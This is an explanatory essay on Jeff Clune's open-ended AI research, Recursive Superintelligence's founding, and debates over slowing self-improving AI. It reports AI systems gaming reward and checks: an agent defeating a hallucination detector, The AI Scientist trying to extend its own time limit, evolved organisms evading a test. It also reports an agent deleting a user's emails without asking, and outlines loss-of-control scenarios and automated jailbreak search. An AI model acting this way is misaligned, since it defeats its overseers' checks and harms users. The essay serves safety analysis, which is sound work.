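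Human evolution illustrates all three levels. Evolution had no designer, but Ecoffet and colleagues treat it as if its ideal objective had been a beneficial general intelligence. The explicit incentive was to survive and reproduce, which has no obvious connection with that objective, yet the process produced human beings. Human beings pursue goals that differ from both. Hunger and sexual desire led our ancestors to eat and have children. These drives have stayed much the same, but the environment has changed. Today people use birth control, and in rich countries obesity and drug addiction kill more people than starvation does.

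Ecoffet and colleagues think this gap may be partly good. People can use reason, which evolved because it helped them survive, to examine their desires and pursue something better. A society devoted entirely to reproduction would eliminate love, justice and creativity as inefficient. On this view, nearly everything of moral worth exists because humans went beyond what evolution rewarded, and it may be desirable for artificial agents to go beyond the incentives of the search that produced them.

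This conflicts with the usual aim of alignment research, which is to give an AI the right objective and ensure it keeps to it. The standard worry is that a superintelligence will pursue a trivial or slightly wrong goal, such as making paperclips, with disastrous results. An agent able to question its goal might avoid that disaster, but it could also abandon a goal that people had chosen well. The human example doesn't show which is more likely, because humans judge the result by human values. A designer who wanted only to maximize copies of certain genes would regard birth control as a serious alignment failure. Ecoffet and colleagues mention one possible solution, that capable agents might reason their way to objective moral truths, though philosophers dispute whether such truths exist.

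The evidence on whether people can steer an open-ended process is mixed. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, but the cane toads released in Australia to control a pest did great ecological damage and left the pest unaffected. Ecoffet and colleagues offer few confident recommendations and propose experiments instead. One is to run a search for a while, split it into several copies with different random seeds, and measure how far the copies diverge. If they end up in similar places, the outcome is at least partly predictable. Another is a benchmark in which MAP-Elites must find good solutions for a list of desirable cells without ever finding one for a list of forbidden cells. This would test whether a search can avoid dangerous discoveries entirely, which matters when a single one could cause serious harm.

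### Loopholes that searches have found

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories that researchers had long told each other about searches that did something nobody intended, each reported by the people involved. In one, Karl Sims wanted simulated creatures made of connected blocks to evolve ways of moving over land. He scored each creature by its average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. The creatures evolved to be tall and rigid, and they gained speed by falling over. Some somersaulted to go further. To prevent this, Sims had to let each creature settle at the start of the simulation before he rewarded any movement.

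Another case is more directly relevant to safety testing. Charles Ofria was studying how digital organisms cope with high mutation rates, and he wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. After each mutation, his system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and eliminated the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level for a time and then began to rise. Ofria discovered that every test used the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to recognise those inputs and stop copying themselves, in effect "playing dead".

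He then gave the test environment the same random inputs as the normal one. This helped, but copying rates still rose. Organisms now only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying. One that performed them half the time had a 50 per cent chance of passing the test, and could copy itself faster afterwards. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and eliminating, in real time, any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

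Lehman and colleagues chose these stories from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection, so the stories show that such things happen but not how often. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) adds 26 cases from across machine learning and argues that foundation models have not solved the problem and can make it worse.

Clune's own recent systems have also behaved in unintended ways. *The AI Scientist* (2024) reports that its system sometimes tried to extend its time limit when an experiment ran too long, instead of making the experiment faster. In a side experiment by Zhang and colleagues, meant to reduce hallucination in the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent scored well by defeating the detection method instead of hallucinating less. Neither incident did serious harm, and Zhang and colleagues found no malicious behaviour in their agents. They ran every agent in an isolated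 environment with strict time limits and recorded each change to its code. Precautions for The AI Scientist have been less thorough, and the 2026 preprint on it, *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, still listed minimal isolation among the system's limitations.

Specification gaming also occurs outside open-ended search. Sims rewarded a fixed goal, speed, and the hallucination experiment also had a fixed goal. These cases are good evidence that a strong search will exploit a badly chosen measure. The argument that open-ended search is harder to control than other kinds rests mainly on its designers having only indirect influence over the results. Zhang and colleagues add a reason specific to self-improvement. If the benchmark leaves out something important, such as safety, each generation could amplify the faults of the one before.

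### The argument for putting safety first

In 2019, Clune asked AI-GA researchers to take precautions, stay in constant contact with safety researchers and ideally do safety research themselves. He also argued for more investment in AI-GAs. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2026) goes further. It calls on researchers to address the risks before they continue developing open-ended AI, on governments to require audits of sufficiently capable systems, and on the companies that deploy such systems to assess catastrophic risks with outside parties.

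Their main argument is that a safety approval expires. Suppose that an observer has seen a system's first t outputs and has formed a model, M, of what it does. Let L(M, A) be the model's error in predicting a later output A. Sheth and colleagues call the system open-ended if it meets two conditions:

- Novelty: for any later output A, there is an even later output B that the same model predicts less well, so that on average L(M, A) < L(M, B).
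- Learnability: an observer who has seen more outputs predicts any given future output better.

An output counts as acceptably safe if its expected harm, given what the observer knows at the time, is below a chosen threshold. An inspector might correctly approve the outputs expected next week, but an output next year could still exceed that threshold. Conventional testing checks a model once and is only reliable if the model stays much the same, whereas an open-ended system by definition keeps changing.

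This is a strong argument against approving such a system once and leaving it to run. It does not show that the system will become dangerous, because an output can be hard to predict and still harmless. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that novelty and learnability alone do not imply a loss of alignment. The prediction error grows for an observer who stops watching at time t, but by the learnability condition, an observer who keeps watching gets better at predicting what comes next. This supports the continuous oversight that Sheth and colleagues recommend.

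Sheth and colleagues also describe a three-way trade-off between speed, novelty and safety, in which improving any two must worsen the third. They call it structural but do not prove it. Their example is OpenClaw, an AI agent that reportedly gained over 300,000 users within 60 days of its launch, while an audit found 512 vulnerabilities in its registry of add-on skills. Any software that grows so fast might have the same problem. In another example, an OpenClaw agent began deleting a user's emails after it lost an earlier instruction to ask first. This memory failure could also happen to an agent that never produced anything new. They present these incidents as early signs, since fully open-ended systems are not yet in wide use. They also say they do not want to constrain open-ended research broadly, which is hard to reconcile with their demand that safety come before further development.

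### Open-ended search as a safety tool

In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, Clune argues that open-ended search can also make AI safer, because it can automatically find a model's weaknesses and help repair them. His most general example is Automated Capability Discovery. *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) introduced this method, in which one model, the "scientist", invents tasks for another, the "subject". The two can be copies of the same model. As in OMNI-EPIC, the scientist draws on an archive of earlier tasks, writes each new one as code, and discards it if it is not interestingly new. It also adjusts the difficulty according to how easily the subject solves its tasks. The subject attempts each task several times, and the program records a capability if the subject consistently succeeds and a failure if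 it consistently fails.

With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks in 25 broad groups, at about ten cents per task. GPT-4o solved a logic puzzle with 17 clues but failed to make three simple edits to a sentence. Human reviewers considered 92.2 per cent of the tasks clear and valid. The automatic scores agreed well with human judgements (an F1 score of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement), but agreement fell on the hardest tasks, and the automatic scores were slightly too high.

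One success Lu and colleagues highlight shows why this matters. GPT-4o had to identify a solid from its outlines. The front view is a square 4 units high with a triangle 3 units high on top, for a total height of 7, but the side view is 5 units high. No solid fits both descriptions. GPT-4o answered that it was a pyramid, and gave its height first as 3 and then as 5.

The search was also far from complete. About a fifth of the proposals were still new after 5,000 rounds. With Claude Sonnet 3.5 as the scientist, the search found 2,873 new tasks for GPT-4o, many of them of kinds that GPT-4o had not proposed. Lu and colleagues recommend using the method to supplement, not replace, existing safety tests. They tested only single text replies, so the results provide little evidence of what a model might do as an agent over a long task.

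Clune's other examples are methods for finding particular kinds of failure. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) builds on MAP-Elites to fill a grid of risk categories and attack styles with prompts that get unsafe answers from a language model. *Foundation Model Self-Play* (Dharna, Lu and Clune, 2025) uses foundation models to write and improve competing strategies in code, including attacks on a language model's safeguards in a simple simulation. Thought Cloning, an earlier method by Shengran Hu and Clune, trains an agent to put its reasoning into words as it acts, so that people can look for dangerous plans. This helps only if the words reflect what drives the agent's behaviour.

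Finding failures makes it possible to repair them, but the repairs may not hold against a new search. Samvelyan and colleagues trained a Llama 2 model to refuse the prompts they had found. The success rate of similar prompts held back from training fell from 92 to 0.3 per cent, but a fresh search against the retrained model still reached a success rate of 39 per cent. That is a large improvement, and they expect further rounds to help. Nguyen and colleagues had less success with their digit network. After 15 rounds of retraining on the images that had fooled it, evolution still found new ones that it labelled with 99.99 per cent confidence. Retraining worked much better on the photograph network, where the median confidence fell from 88.1 to 11.7 per cent. But that network had partly learned to recognise how the images were drawn, and it also identified 45 of 70 recognisable pictures as products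 of the same drawing method.

All these tests examine a model that stays the same while the testers work. A self-improving system would keep changing, so controlling it would require checks inside the loop that can reject a change or stop the process. Zhang and colleagues suggest including a part that the agents cannot modify and that could halt the rest of the system. But the search can also exploit a check inside the loop, as it did with their hallucination detector. Ofria's organisms got past two versions of a separate test, and he stopped them only by continuously monitoring every line of descent. He could do this because he knew exactly what to measure, the copying rate, but nobody has an equally exact measure of whether an AI's values match human ones.

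## Extreme risk, regulation and the case for building self-improving AI

There is no exact measure of an AI's values, so governments have to decide who must prove what before a powerful system goes ahead. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) puts the burden of proof on the developer. The paper began as a preprint, and *Science* published it in May 2024. Clune is one of its 25 authors, who also include the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, so the text shows which proposals he endorsed but not how he would have worded them.

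### What the *Science* paper proposes

Bengio and colleagues warn of large-scale social harm, malicious use, and an irreversible loss of human control over AI systems that act on their own. The worst outcome they consider is human extinction. An AI might pursue a goal nobody intended because its training reward did not fully capture what its developers wanted, or because it met situations that its training data did not cover. It could then win people's trust, acquire money, copy itself across servers and become very hard to stop. People could also lose control without any scheming by an AI. Companies, governments and armies might hand over more and more decisions because AI is faster and cheaper than people, and because rivals who skipped the human checks would outcompete them.

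Bengio and colleagues estimate that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications are about safety. They ask major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, including better tests. Existing tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot reliably show that it lacks one, since a slightly different set-up or further training may bring out an ability the tests missed.

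This weakness in testing is one reason they want developers to write safety cases, as aircraft and medical-device makers already do. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system will stay within agreed limits. They propose several other duties:

- Developers of the most powerful systems would give outside auditors full access from the start of development, and would be liable for harm they could have foreseen and prevented.
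- Governments would protect whistleblowers, require incident reports, keep a register of the most powerful systems and monitor the use of supercomputers. They would also be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems, or halt it.
- Until such laws exist, major AI companies would publish "if-then" commitments, which set out the safety measures they will take if they find particular dangerous abilities in their systems.

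Strict requirements would take effect automatically when AI reached certain capabilities, and would relax if progress slowed. Small, predictable models and low-risk academic research would avoid most of the regulatory burden. These proposals don't call for a halt to AI development, so Clune could sign the paper and later build powerful AI without contradicting himself, as long as he accepted the requirements.

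### Clune's advice to governments

Most of what is known about Clune's policy work comes from his own CV. In 2023 he spoke privately with Chuck Schumer, then majority leader of the US Senate, about AI regulation. That year he also gave feedback on the Council of Europe's AI treaty and advised the Canadian government on AI safety regulation. A Canadian deputy minister and Yoshua Bengio later invited him to join the Responsible and Safe AI Advisory Group, which advises the government on AI risks. The CV dates the invitation to 2024 and lists the role as running from 2025 to the present.

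From 2024 to 2025 Clune chaired the AI Trust and Safety Committee at the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre. He was also a scientific adviser to LawZero, Bengio's non-profit for safer AI, in 2025 and 2026. The Center for AI Safety gave him computing resources worth 423,101 Canadian dollars for safety research in 2024. His CV lists these roles but not the advice he gave, so the *Science* paper is the clearest public guide to the regulation he supports.

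### The founding of Recursive

Recursive Superintelligence announced itself in May 2026, four months after its founding. According to The Next Web's *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million to build AI* (2026), the company raised $650 million at a valuation of $4.65 billion. GV, the venture-capital arm of Google's parent company, led the round with Greycroft, and the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD also invested. Richard Socher, formerly chief scientist at Salesforce, runs the company, and Clune is one of seven other co-founders. In May 2026 it had fewer than 30 employees and no product.

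On its homepage, Recursive describes AI that improves itself through open-ended algorithms as the fastest path to superintelligence. The company plans to automate AI research first and then every other science. This business plan is close to Clune's 2019 thesis. The Next Web reports that the first milestone is a system with the abilities of "50,000 doctors" (presumably people with doctorates, not physicians) that would automate AI research.

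In July, Amazon (2026) announced that Recursive would pay $410 million over several years to run its research system on Amazon's cloud. Socher said in the announcement that Recursive's advantage would compound as its research loops ran autonomously.

### Do the benefits outweigh the risks?

In his May 2026 essay, *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, Clune writes that he has thought about the question for more than a decade and has lost sleep over it. He thinks the benefits of superintelligence outweigh the risks and that humanity will inevitably make self-improving AI. He concludes that people who care about safety should help build it, and adds that its methods can make AI development safer.

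The benefits he has in mind include cures for all diseases, material abundance, an end to the destruction of ecosystems, and an excellent, almost free education for everyone. He expects massive disruption along the way and says society will have to rethink how it shares resources. But he gives no estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. In a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, the typical respondent put the chance of human extinction or something similarly severe at 5 per cent, as Fortune (2026) reports. The figure rose to 10 per cent when the question was specifically about humans losing control of advanced AI.

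Some people would accept a risk of that size to end disease. They are comparing building superintelligence with never building it, but the more practical choice is between building it sooner and building it later. In a reply to the essay, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, said Clune had left open whether sooner is better.

As a rough calculation, suppose the benefits of superintelligence would be spread evenly over the next thousand years. Waiting one year would lose about a thousandth of them, so the wait would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of a permanent catastrophe by more than about 0.1 percentage points. For benefits spread over T years, the threshold is roughly 1/T. Anyone who expects superintelligence to bring lasting benefits should therefore be willing to wait for even a small gain in safety.

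Clune could give two good answers. Waiting would harm people who are alive now, including the children with leukaemia he mentions in the essay. Someone who cares more about people alive now than about people centuries from now will accept much less delay. He could also deny that waiting would reduce the risk at all, since a pause by careful developers might only let careless ones catch up. That answer depends on whether anyone could slow the whole field down.

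### Inevitable, but when?

There is strong evidence that self-improving AI does not depend on Recursive. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which Claude models try to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast. In May 2025, Claude made it about 3 times as fast on average, and by April 2026 a newer Claude model made it about 52 times as fast.

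*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports an estimate by METR, which measures what AI can do. METR found that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they would previously have in two. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI help with coding, with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic commissioned the study and redacted the evidence that METR had found most useful, so outsiders can't fully check the figure. But even a much smaller effect would mean that AI is already speeding up AI development at a large company.

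This makes self-improving AI likely but doesn't establish when it should arrive. If it came ten years later, Clune would still have been right that it was inevitable, and safety researchers would have had ten more years. Anthropic writes that recursive self-improvement "is not inevitable". It also says that slowing the technology down would probably be good if there were an effective way to do it, a statement that Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts* quotes with some scorn. Anthropic has not stopped, and Scientific American reports that critics are unconvinced by its proposal for a coordinated slowdown.

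Clune had already appealed to inevitability in 2019 to explain why he was publishing an argument for a path he considered more dangerous. Inevitability is a better reason to publish than to build, because publishing at least warns other people about what may be coming, while a company with $650 million may also bring it closer.

On 28 July 2026, the day of Amazon's announcement about Recursive, 1,134 employees of AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The GitHub user akrolsmir copied the list that day (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). It includes Adrien Ecoffet, who wrote with Clune about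 the safety of open-ended AI, and Dawn Song and Anca Dragan, who co-wrote the *Science* paper with him. The chief executive of Inherent, a small London AI company, also signed.

The signatories accept that slowing down alone would put any company at too great a disadvantage. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) is about this problem. Conitzer's *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) analyses the decision to start recursive self-improvement as a game between two parties who face the same choice. The table gives invented payoffs for company A, whose rival is company B.

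| Company A's choice | If B waits | If B starts |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 3 | 0 |
| Start, confident of staying in control | 4 | 1 |
| Start, afraid of losing control | 2 | 1 |

If A is confident of staying in control, it does better by starting, whatever B does. B reasons the same way, so both start and get 1 each, although both would have got 3 by waiting. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it supports Clune's pessimism. But if A fears losing control, starting alone is worth only 2, and A does best to wait as long as it trusts B to wait too. The companies then need a way to check on each other, which is the kind of tool the signatories want governments to help develop. So whether a race is inevitable depends partly on how dangerous the companies think it is. Conitzer argues that nobody yet has a clear framework for thinking about likely outcomes, which makes it harder for the companies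 to agree on the payoffs.

Pressure for a slowdown has grown since Clune wrote his essay. In September, Amodei published a three-step plan for pacing AI development, according to Newsroom America. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that later that month Clune's best-known co-authors, Bengio and Hinton, joined scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic in urging governments to act. They warned that automating AI research, which Clune's company is trying to do, could set off an intelligence explosion. In November, the magazine *Reason* reported that US congressman Greg Casar had called a ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

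Clune could reply that a ban in one country would not bind developers elsewhere, and that no international agreement exists. Small experiments would also be hard to police, since some of Recursive's own test runs take five minutes on a single chip. Large ones are easier to find because they need computing contracts like the one Recursive signed with Amazon, and the *Science* paper recommends monitoring such contracts. A slowdown therefore looks difficult but possible. Clune could also support one while continuing to build, as Amodei does, though Clune's essay does not discuss this option.

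### Should careful people build it?

Even if nobody can prevent self-improving AI, it doesn't follow that every careful person should work on it. A new company adds to the competition, which the *Science* paper warns leads companies to cut corners. Good intentions may not protect a company from this pressure. Fortune reports that in September a researcher resigned from Anthropic, a company known for its concern about safety, and warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives.

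Clune's best answer is that one more company barely changes the pace when much larger ones are already automating their research. But if Recursive is too small to speed up the field, it may also be too small to make the field safer. He can avoid this problem only if safety methods spread more easily than capabilities do. That is plausible for a method like Rainbow Teaming, which any company can use on its own models once it is public. It is less plausible if rivals can also copy Recursive's faster training methods.

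Greenblatt also said that the essay does not settle which ways of influencing the outcome matter most. A computer scientist who wants self-improving AI to go well could co-found a company, advise governments, work on safety at a larger company or join a non-profit such as LawZero. Clune has tried several of these. He writes that he feels compelled to help make the technology go well, but he doesn't explain why founding a company would achieve more than the alternatives.

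The safety methods he cites do not settle this either, because researchers developed them without a company devoted to self-improvement. Automated Capability Discovery, for example, came from his university group and used existing language models. The Anthropic experiment in which AI agents beat human researchers at using a weak model to supervise a strong one is better evidence for his view. Anthropic reports that in about a week, two people closed 23 per cent of the gap between the weak model's performance and what the strong one could do when trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. If results like this hold up, automated research could help safety keep pace with capabilities, and people who know how to build such systems would be valuable to that work. However, the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale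 models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

### Recursive's safety commitments

The argument that careful people should build self-improving AI also depends on how careful they are. Recursive's check for specification gaming is a precaution, but mainly against false results. The company's broader statements about safety are short. The table compares the duties in the *Science* paper with the contents of Recursive's homepage, Clune's essay and the Amazon announcement.

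| *Science* paper | Recursive's public statements |
|---|---|
| At least a third of AI research budgets for safety and ethical use | A promise to "prioritize safety", with no figure |
| A safety case from developers of the most powerful systems | AI that runs experiments on how to improve itself safely, but no safety case |
| Full access for outside auditors from the start | No mention of auditors |
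| If-then commitments with specific abilities and responses | A promise to scale safety work "as needed", with no thresholds |

The comparison is a little unfair to a young company. Bengio and colleagues addressed their budget request and if-then commitments to major companies and reserved the closest scrutiny for a few systems trained on billion-dollar supercomputers. Recursive has shown nothing on that scale so far. Clune's promise to do more as the technology becomes more powerful also resembles the paper's idea of requirements that tighten as AI improves.

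But the paper calls for companies to state the trigger in advance. This matters especially for a company that hopes for rapid, compounding progress, because a dangerous ability might appear before anyone had agreed what to do about it. The paper also calls for developers to deal with the risks of the next generation of systems before taking dangerous steps, and Recursive's stated goal is superintelligence.

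Clune also has a financial interest in the answer. The size of his stake is not public, but at the May valuation every 1 per cent of the company was worth $46.5 million. He says in the essay that he co-founded Recursive but does not discuss what he stands to gain. He was promoting AI-GAs seven years before the company existed, so the money can't explain why he first came to believe in them, but it could still affect his judgement now. Recursive alone currently decides when it needs more safety work, and a delay could cost its founders and investors a great deal. Bengio and colleagues wanted outsiders to scrutinise companies' commitments. Recursive could largely meet this objection by naming the abilities that would make it pause and letting independent auditors look for them.
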